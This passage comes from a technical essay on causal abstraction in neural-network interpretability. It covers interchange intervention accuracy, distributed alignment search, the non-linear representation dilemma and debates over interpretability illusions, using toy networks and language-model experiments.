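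The algorithm also predicts when a swap should leave the answer unchanged. With the source (0,0,0,1), the copied values of h3 and h4 are (0,1) instead of (1,0). Both pairs mean "differs", so the answer should stay "no", and y is still 0.01.

There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for swapping B2, another 256 for swapping B1, and 4,096 for swapping both from separate sources. There is no need to run them all, because the second layer uses h1 to h4 only through the two sums in the table. After any of these swaps each sum is still 0 or 1, so the four rows cover every case.

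The definition excludes some interventions. An experimenter could set h3 and h4 both to 1, which no input does, because x3 − x4 and x4 − x3 cannot both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard read B2 as 1 whenever h3 equals h4, so the pair would count as matching. But the network would behave as if the pair differed, since h3 + h4 would be 2. They avoid this contradiction by limiting constructive abstraction to values that arise on some input. The algorithm is then a true description of how the network handles the states it can normally reach, but the definition does not cover other states.

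### Scoring a match

A trained network seldom matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure the match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If every input were its own source, the swaps would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy on the task.

The pair-comparing network shows how the score behaves when an analyst looks for B2 in the wrong place. The figures below count all 256 combinations of base and source:

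| Part matched to B2 | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h3 and h4 together | 256 | 100% |
| h3 alone | 176 | 69% |
| k4 alone | 160 | 62.5% |
| a neuron with no effect on the output | 128 | 50% |

An idle neuron scores 50% because half of the sources have the same value of B2 as the base, and for those the algorithm predicts no change. A score of 69% is therefore only 19 points above the baseline. That baseline depends on which inputs the researcher pairs up, and could be close to 100% if most sources had the same value of B2 as the base.

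The row for k4 shows that the criterion requires more than correlation. On ordinary runs k4 is 0 when the second pair matches and 1 when it differs, so a probe could read B2 from it without error. But if we copy k4 alone from the source (0,0,1,1) into the base (1,1,1,0), y becomes 1 and the answer stays "no", while the algorithm predicts "yes". The output also depends on the neuron k2, which still holds the old result of comparing the two pairs. So k4 affects the output but isn't B2, because B2 has to carry all the information about the second pair that the rest of the algorithm uses.

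Ablation is a weaker test than interchange interventions. Setting h3 and h4 to 0 makes the network act as if the second pair always matched. Setting both to their average over the 16 inputs, which is 0.25 for each, makes it act as if the second pair always differed. Each ablation leaves the network right on 8 of the 16 inputs, but the two give opposite answers on every input. An experimenter who recorded only the accuracy would see 50% both times and learn nothing about what the two neurons hold. With interchange interventions, the algorithm has to predict the answer that follows from each value, including the cases where the answer shouldn't change.

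IIA averages the results of interventions, but they can be summarised in other ways. It is a special case of what *Causal Abstraction* calls approximate transformation, which requires a measure of how close two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results. Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed taking the largest discrepancy instead of the average. If 255 of 256 swaps succeed, the average is 99.6%, but the algorithm fails when judged by the largest discrepancy. Some tolerance is probably unavoidable for large language models, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability on them as aiming for approximate abstraction in practice.

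Tolerance also raises the question of errors again. Suppose a network follows the pair-comparing algorithm except on one input, where it classifies two different objects as the same. By the strict definition, it implements a variant of the algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this but add that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the odd answer. That reason comes from outside the causal match, much as the standard for a broken adding machine did.

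### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction needs separate groups of neurons, which trained networks often don't provide. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. Rounded to two decimals, it is:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

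o = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The network's output is read as "true" when o is above 0, which happens only on (1,1). The candidate algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then computes the AND of the two.

Suppose h1 stores the first input. Take the base (0,1) and the source (1,1). If we copy the stored first input from the source run into the base run, the algorithm's answer becomes "true". The same copy in the network raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94, so o is −0.26 and the answer is still "false". The match fails, although the network gets every input right.

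But the weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, and the hidden layer only rotates the two inputs by that angle. Reversing the rotation gives two new variables, r1 and r2, which equal x1 and x2 exactly. Copying r1 from the source gives r1 = 1 and r2 = 1. The corresponding neuron values are h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, so o is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The results of all the other swaps also match the algorithm's predictions. The earlier test failed because it treated single neurons as the variables, while each stored input was spread over both neurons.

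An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses a network's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network as re-expressed by some permitted alignment map. They call this *abstraction under translation*.

Changing r1 moves both neurons by amounts that depend on their current values, so it is not a hard intervention on them. *Causal Abstraction* therefore extends the theory to operations that turn old mechanisms into new ones, provided they combine as hard interventions do. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. For example, if we set the tens digit of 482 to 5 and the units digit to 7, we get 457 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 afterwards gives 497, whether or not we had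 first set it to 5. Flipping a bit fails the second condition, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

These two laws might be the weaker kind of independence that Chalmers's account needed once variables could share parts. But the changes defined by any invertible alignment map obey both laws automatically, so the laws don't rule out any of these maps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show how permissive a formal definition of implementation can be, using a circuit with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. Nothing depends on D1. We can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible, and the circuit implements the pair-comparing algorithm under it. Setting B1 to 0 in the circuit means fixing D1 at 0 and rewriting D2's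 mechanism so that D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair differs.

Many people would say that this circuit doesn't compare the pairs separately and then compare the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that reaction but attribute it to intuitions about good explanation. They are inclined to keep the permissive definition, because an experimenter can use the map to control the circuit. But the map also gives an idle variable a role in an algorithm. To exclude such cases, the definition must limit which alignment maps count.

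### Learning a rotation

The usual limit is to allow only rotations, or more generally linear maps, in which every new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. Searching by hand is hopeless even for groups of whole neurons. As Mueller and colleagues note, a layer of n neurons has 2^n possible subsets, which is about 10^30 for a layer of 100. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced the search with training, in a method they call *distributed alignment search* (DAS):

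1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and one or more sources, rotate the activations, copy the chosen dimensions from the sources into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to make the two agree more often.
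5. Repeat with other bases and sources, and report the IIA of the final rotation.

The network's own weights don't change. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then looks for a place in the network where it fits. Researchers originally chose the number of dimensions in step 1 by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this choice part of the training by using adjustable boundaries between each variable's dimensions, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

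The best-known test of DAS uses *hierarchical equality*, the pair-comparing task with objects instead of bits. Psychologists have used this task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it involves judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and several other primates have not. Some researchers argued that it requires a symbolic system and that neural networks couldn't generalise on it in the right way.

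Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on the task until it made no errors, then tested whether it computes "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" as intermediate values. When they treated sets of neurons as the variables, they found no exact match to the algorithm. When they used a learned rotation instead, IIA reached 100%. This is good evidence that the earlier failure came from the choice of variables and that a network without built-in symbols can be organised like the symbolic algorithm, though it does not prove that the network had to be organised this way to solve the task.

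A second experiment in the same paper shows that IIA can be perfect even when the model doesn't store the algorithm's intermediate variable as a separate value. A language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm had one intermediate variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS again reached an IIA of 100%. But the researchers could split the part of the layer that DAS had found into separate representations of the two words. The model was storing the pair of words there, rather than a separate value for their relation. Each swap still had the predicted effect because copying both words from a source also copies the relation between them.

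In the hierarchical equality network, the corresponding representations did not split into representations of the separate objects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the network had computed the relation without retaining the objects. The two cases differ much as a machine that counts differs from one that only stores its inputs, and IIA alone did not reveal this difference.

### Are the variables really linear?

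A rotation can find a variable only if the variable occupies its own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space within the layer. The assumption that networks store information in such spaces is the *linear representation hypothesis*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter and a looser alternative. The stricter hypothesis treats individual neurons as the units of storage, and it fits plain constructive abstraction. The evidence for it includes Andrej Karpathy's 2015 observation that a single neuron in a language model carried meaningful information. The looser hypothesis allows information to take any shape.

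One reason to expect linear storage is that later layers start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so they can use linearly stored information with little further computation. Neuroscientists have used a similar argument for comparing brains and models by linear regression, although some think arbitrary linear maps are already too permissive and others think they are too strict.

The experimental support is broad. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used linear methods to look for causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and other tasks. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located by linear maps also helped predict how a model would behave on new versions of a task. That result is more persuasive than another high IIA would be, because the maps had to be informative about inputs outside the original task. However, these studies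 all assumed linearity in order to search, so they can show that linear variables exist but could not have found any that are stored in another way.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called "onion" representations. A vector's direction stood for the symbol and its order of magnitude for the position. Suppose the first position has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. A sequence with the symbol "a" in the first and third positions then has the value 1.01 along the direction for "a". No direction is reserved for the first position, so a rotation can't separate the positions.

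Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but Nanda and colleagues cast doubt on that claim the same year. Engels and colleagues found features in pretrained language models that need more than one dimension. This counts against the idea that every feature is a single direction, though a feature that fills a plane is still linear in the sense that DAS requires.

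Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, citing the Engels result among others, but Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. They disagree partly over what counts as linear, and partly over whether information that a model encodes is also a variable that its computation uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard do expect that researchers will have to deal with more complex shapes, and cite two 2026 papers on the geometry that models naturally develop.

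A researcher who allows only rotations as alignment maps will miss any variables that the network encodes non-linearly, and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't run a certain algorithm. More flexible maps could find these variables, but Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly weak conditions.

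## Can every algorithm be found in every network?

If an alignment map may be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. Sutter and colleagues proved this for interchange interventions, under five assumptions. A network that compares two pairs of objects would then implement both the algorithm that checks each pair first and one that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*, because linear maps may miss variables, but with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves the task can be found.

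The five assumptions are:

1. *The possible inputs form a list*, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but arbitrary real numbers don't.
2. *No layer loses information about the input.* Two different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. *Every output is reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
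4. *The algorithm fits into the network.* Each variable gets a neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. *The network solves the task.*

Sutter and colleagues regard the second and third assumptions as the strongest. The XOR network violates the second, because its two neurons have the same activations for the input (0,1) as for (1,0). But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies it, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests that unreachable tokens are rare in practice.

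### How the proof builds the map

As in DAS, the experimenter applies the alignment map φ (phi) before copying a variable and reverses it afterwards:

h_new = φ⁻¹(copy(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

The AND network from the previous section is small enough to show how the proof uses both steps. Its two neurons only rotate the inputs, its output is o = h1 + h2 − 1.8, and its answer is "true" when o is above 0. A different algorithm also computes AND, using a variable E that records whether the two inputs are equal and giving the answer "E and x1". Someone could claim that the network runs this algorithm, even though nothing in the network compares the inputs.

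The map gives each of the four ordinary states a serial number and writes that number into both new variables:

| Input | New variables | Reading of the first variable as E |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1, 1) | equal |
| (0,1) | (2, 2) | different |
| (1,0) | (3, 3) | different |
| (1,1) | (4, 4) | equal |

The second variable is the spare one, and it records the base. Suppose the base is (1,0) and the source is (0,0). Copying the first variable gives (1, 3). The 1 means that E is now "equal" and the 3 means that x1 is 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". No input produces (1, 3), so we can choose which activations the inverse map sends it to. We choose h1 = h2 = 5, which makes o equal to 8.2, and the network also outputs "true". The algorithm outputs "true" on three of the 12 mismatched combinations like this and "false" on the other nine. We can give each one its own activations on the correct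 side of the threshold, which makes IIA 100%.

The full proof does this layer by layer, using all five assumptions. The second makes every input uniquely identifiable. The third ensures that some activations produce the required answer, and because a tiny change to them doesn't change the answer, there are uncountably many to choose from. The first ensures that only countably many states and combinations need a place among these activations, so free places never run out. The fourth supplies the spare variable, and the fifth covers ordinary runs, which the map leaves unchanged.

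In this construction the network carries out none of the algorithm's steps. Whoever defines the map has already worked out which serial numbers mean "equal", as with Chalmers's machine that only stores its inputs. They have also chosen activations that already yield the right answer after each swap. Unlike Putnam's mapping, which redescribed a single run of a rock, this one passes every interchange test.

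A rotation couldn't do the same in the AND network. Both neurons are 0 on the input (0,0), so copying any component from that run into the run on (1,0) can't make the second run's activation vector longer than its original length of 1. The sum h1 + h2 is then at most 1.41, which is short of 1.8. The network still answers "false" where the algorithm predicts "true", so this one swap refutes the claim if only rotations are allowed.

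### High scores without the ability

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map. The first used single neurons as they are, the second allowed rotations, and the third was a *reversible residual network* (RevNet), a neural network whose input can always be computed from its output. Adding layers makes a RevNet more flexible. For the hierarchical equality task, the maps were trained on 1,280,000 interventions and tested on 10,000 new ones.

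The network for this task had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of cases correctly. When the map was a rotation, IIA for the pair comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the fall doesn't by itself show where the network holds the comparisons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the detailed model each variable is represented. Sutter and colleagues also tested an untrained network with random weights, and their most flexible map still reached an IIA above 80%.

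The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would give. A perfect map exists for this algorithm too if the theorem's assumptions hold. When the team trained a RevNet on only 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99% on those same interventions, but on the full training set it never got above 55%. The RevNet probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

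Measurements of the activations support this explanation. Among the sampled inputs, the closest two were on average 0.085 apart. By the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart, while activations for inputs that differed in at least one of the pair comparisons were still at least 0.015 apart. The network seems to keep the identity of the first object, but in differences about 45 times smaller than those that separate the comparison results. A map that recovers the object has to magnify these small differences, and the measurements give no evidence that the network uses them.

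The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second name is repeated, so the answer is the first; if the first name were repeated, the answer would be the second. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer of models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task.

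A RevNet reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. It could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The team suggests that these small models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes information about the input harder to extract. If so, the score depends more on how accessible that information is than on whether the model can do the task.

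The proof suggests how a model can pass the test without being able to do the task. The base and source are almost always different sentences, so nearly every swap creates a combination that doesn't occur in an ordinary run. There are few constraints on where the map puts that combination. The model only has to preserve information about the sentences and be able to output either name.

The model with 410 million parameters starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. Rotations reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

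### Linear maps and the price of flexibility

These results make a practical case for allowing only linear maps, since rotations distinguished the trained model from the random one. Sutter and colleagues say the pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't offer an argument for it. Such an argument would have to show that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and linear searches alone can't show that. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

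Other work suggests that requiring maps to be linear is too coarse a restriction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A condition like that would rule out maps that work by magnifying tiny differences, such as those between the first objects above. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and that adding a general linear step to a rotation raises this risk. It still recommends more expressive maps for tasks where simple ones fail, provided researchers check the pathways they find.

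Another proposal is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. The Pythia results give this some support, because the complexity needed for a perfect score fell from eight RevNet layers to one or two as the model trained. A researcher could report IIA at each level of complexity instead of a single IIA. But the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine how to weigh accuracy against complexity. For example, if a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer RevNet scores 100%, the theory gives no basis for deciding which is better evidence.

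Researchers had the same trouble with probes, because a complex enough probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to read from the network. They tried controlling for memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe, but Sutter and colleagues think the debate was never settled.

Any reasonable penalty for complexity would exclude the map in the proof if it were written out as a table. With n inputs and one copied variable, the table would have to place n² − n mismatched combinations, or 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. But the RevNets that succeeded can't have been tables of this kind, because they also worked on interventions that weren't in their training data. A penalty high enough to exclude the table might still allow them.

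### New inputs and random networks

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which means learning the details of particular examples instead of a general rule. The map needs complete information about the network's states, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Requiring a map to work on unseen inputs therefore looks like a good way to tell a discovery from an artefact.

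How well this works depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The 80% on a random network and the near-perfect scores on random Pythia models both came from test data not used to train the maps, so new samples of the same kind don't rule out these alignments. In a further experiment on the indirect-object task, the team trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, and IIA on the test set was low. The map had evidently learned something about the particular names, which an alignment with "the second name comes up again" shouldn't need.

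This harder test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the map. A network might compute a variable for common names but use another mechanism for rare ones, so a map that is correct for the common names would fail on the rare ones. To interpret a failure, we need independent evidence of whether the network processes the new inputs the same way.

A random network makes a useful control because it hasn't learned the task, so any success on it must come from the map or from information that survives by accident. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already found above-chance scores on random networks with DAS. By this standard the eight-layer RevNet's score on the trained Pythia model is worthless as evidence, since it does as well on the random one, whereas the rotation's score retains some value. (The control is related to the control tasks that researchers use for probes.)

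But subtracting a random network's score from the trained network's score is not a reliable test of whether the trained network runs the proposed algorithm. For the two smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored higher than the trained ones, so the difference would be negative. Even a positive difference could arise because training made some information easier for a map to use, without making the network run the algorithm.

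### Control and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still keep the permissive definition of implementation. They see the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments, since it applies even to an account that requires separate parts and correct behaviour under intervention. But they hold that explaining something causally means finding out what would change it, and that by this standard there is nothing wrong with a map that gives perfect control. They compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's (1970), usually presented as good news, that an agent's successful behaviour implies it must have a certain internal structure.

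The AND example shows that this control can mean little. To set E to "equal", the experimenter uses a map that already contains the algorithm's answer and forces the network into a state that produces that answer. This does control the network, but only because the experimenter has run the algorithm separately.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also note that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions very hard to learn, even with reversible networks of many layers. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks performed almost perfectly on the pair comparisons and the indirect-object task. The difficulty of learning the maps is therefore a weak defence against triviality.

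Their main answer is that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. They think a causal abstraction would be all we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time. But we almost always also want to predict, from a small sample of what a system does, what it will do elsewhere, including after further training, on tasks whose boundaries are often vague. A good explanation should help with those predictions.

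Their example is a child who can look at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and say whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". If she has learned the general algorithm for comparing pairs, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. To do so, she has to represent whether the arrows match with the same variable she used for the earlier objects. If she fails, her variable for "these two are the same" represented at most sameness among the things she had practised on.

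A gerrymandered map gives no reason to expect good predictions about a network, because it was fitted to states already observed in that network. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect good predictions only if the algorithm's variables are encoded in a way that is native to the system. They offer this as a partial reason for preferring linear maps, but they also think the right restriction may differ between brains and networks and from task to task. They don't define "native", so a researcher can't use their proposal to decide in advance which maps to allow, but can test a map afterwards by checking its predictions.

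When researchers disagree about which of two algorithms a network runs, the permissive definition usually implies that it runs both. They can still disagree about which one explains the network's behaviour better, and experiments can help answer that question.

### Predicting answers to altered prompts

The most direct evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether variables that DAS had located on ordinary prompts could predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer altered prompts correctly. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works like this on the indirect-object task:

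1. On ordinary prompts, find the part of the activations that holds the position of the right name, first or second.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store that part.
3. Copy it into runs on several older prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Check whether the model now gives the first or second name in each of those prompts, as the algorithm predicts.
5. The better the match, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

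The reasoning is that a model that has computed the usual variable on the new prompt is probably using its usual solution. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

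The table gives results for the indirect-object task and for PriceTag, in which the model says whether a price lies between two limits. The changes should make no difference to someone who understands the task:

| Prompts | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token | Probe on the located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, ordinary | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
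| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |

On ordinary price questions, a probe that ignored causal role beat counterfactual simulation. After a change of currency, the probe was not far above chance, while counterfactual simulation lost little. We should expect this if the probe relied on a pattern that happened to accompany right answers and the simulation relied on something the model used. But the probe on the located variable also fell a long way, to 0.693. Knowing the variable's location accounted for some of the simulation's advantage on this test, but intervening on the variable accounted for more.

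Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of ten kinds of alteration across five tasks. It did less well where nobody had a good algorithm to start from. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an algorithm that captures little more than the multiple-choice format. Their method also predicts only whether an answer will be right and doesn't explain how the model goes wrong.

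Huang and colleagues also found that locations with similar IIA can differ in how well they predict the model's behaviour, and they suggest using that difference to choose between them. Higher IIA generally went with better prediction on ordinary prompts, but this no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness on altered prompts poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

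We could in principle use the same test to choose between maps of different flexibility. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their results don't show whether a RevNet with equally high IIA would predict worse than a linear map on altered prompts. If it predicted just as well, non-linearity alone would be little reason to reject its variables.

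## Can an intervention create the mechanism it seems to reveal?

Researchers can't rule out false matches by using only rotations instead of more flexible maps. Even a rotation that picks out a single direction in a layer can produce one. A patch along that direction may change the output as the algorithm predicts, but through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

### Patching a silent neuron

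Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

The neuron h1 is *disconnected*: it holds x but has no effect on the output. The neuron h2 is *dormant*: it is 0 on every input, but the output would change if something moved it. Only h3 carries the signal. Take a base with x = 1 and a source with x = 5. Patching h3 changes the output to 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2:

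1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source.
2. Measured along the chosen direction, the base is at 1/√2 and the source at 5/√2, so the patch moves the base by 4/√2.
3. That adds 2 to h1 and 2 to h2, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

This patch has the same effect as patching h3 for any two inputs. Patching h1 or h2 alone would do nothing. The patch works because h1 supplies the information about the source and h2 influences the output.

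Transformers have many disconnected directions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8 on the indirect-object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and "name mover" heads in later layers use this to identify the other name. The MLP lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

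Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how far each patch moved the model from the right name towards the wrong one, where 100% means that the two names come out level on average. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three name mover heads can't read.)

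| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the MLP carried the position of the name, copying all its activations should have moved the answer at least slightly the right way. Only copying them along the learned direction did so, and most of that effect depended on activations that can't influence the output. The team could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

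Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had found that changing an MLP's weights could edit a fact even in layers where the model didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it may work by activating a dormant pathway.

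### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and nothing prevents those directions from having a component that has no effect on later layers. A faithful representation will therefore often include such a disconnected component, and removing it can weaken a valid patch.

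Their example is h3 in the copying network. The direction of h3 has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5, so h3 looks like an illusion by this test even though it carries the signal.

The 20% figure comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect in this network, with activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the supposedly illusory direction leaves a remainder that points the same way, so rescaling that remainder also gives 5. Without rescaling, this direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right about the example,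 because the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. They argue that a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and that a patch can score 50% on the other measure by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this kind of worry by arguing that several components share the work in this circuit, so one component can matter without flipping answers alone. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to match the trivial algorithm "give the source's answer", and it would probably fail on other facts.

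The two teams agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the name. Wu and colleagues' own search reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about how to interpret a patch that works through a normally inactive route. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about the network's geometry worth discovering. The copying network can be described as computing x − x + x, where two copies cancel and one remains, and a patch may reveal any of the three. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the copying network, since rotating its hidden layer can swap the "illusory" direction with h3.

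But they argue that a similar redescription of a transformer would have to mix the activations of separate components. They also expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and doubt that all these MLPs contain pairs of representations whose effects cancel. The experiment with random weights supports this doubt, because those weights were untrained and so had learned no representations that could cancel.

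### When gender controls the verb

A false match can occur without a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* describes cases in which the network may use both directions on ordinary inputs but never connects them. Suppose a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject in one direction and its number in another, and only number affects whether the model uses "is" or "are". Someone proposes an obviously wrong algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

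We can write the activations as (gender, number), with −2 for masculine, 2 for feminine, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model uses a plural verb if the second value is above 0. The base, "The man next to the counter", is (−2, −1), and the source, "The woman next to the counter", is (2, −1). The model continues both with "is".

The next patch swaps the component along (1, 1)/√2. The base is at −3/√2 along this direction and the source is at 1/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the base's values and gives (0, 1). The verb changes to "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts, even though the model does not use gender to choose the verb. The opposite swap, from the man into the woman, gives (0, −3), so the verb is "is", which the algorithm also predicts. The ordinary runs show that the algorithm is wrong, because "the woman" still takes "is". They would not reveal the error if the model's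 ordinary answers fit the proposed algorithm.

The direction (1, 1)/√2 is one axis of a 45° rotation, so allowing only rotations doesn't prevent this. It does limit the damage, because this rotation can shift number by only half the difference in gender. If the gender values were −0.1 and 0.1, the number would rise from −1 to −0.9 and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map has no such limit. For one swapped variable, its effect is

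h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w

where r is the direction the map reads from and w the direction it writes to. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, provided that r·w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 10), the small difference in gender of 0.2 adds 2 to the number, and the verb flips.

*Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists whenever one direction separates two classes of input, another steers the output, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each. Without enough separation, magnifying the difference would also flip answers that should stay the same. The paper also proves a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

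### Finding a carry that may not be there

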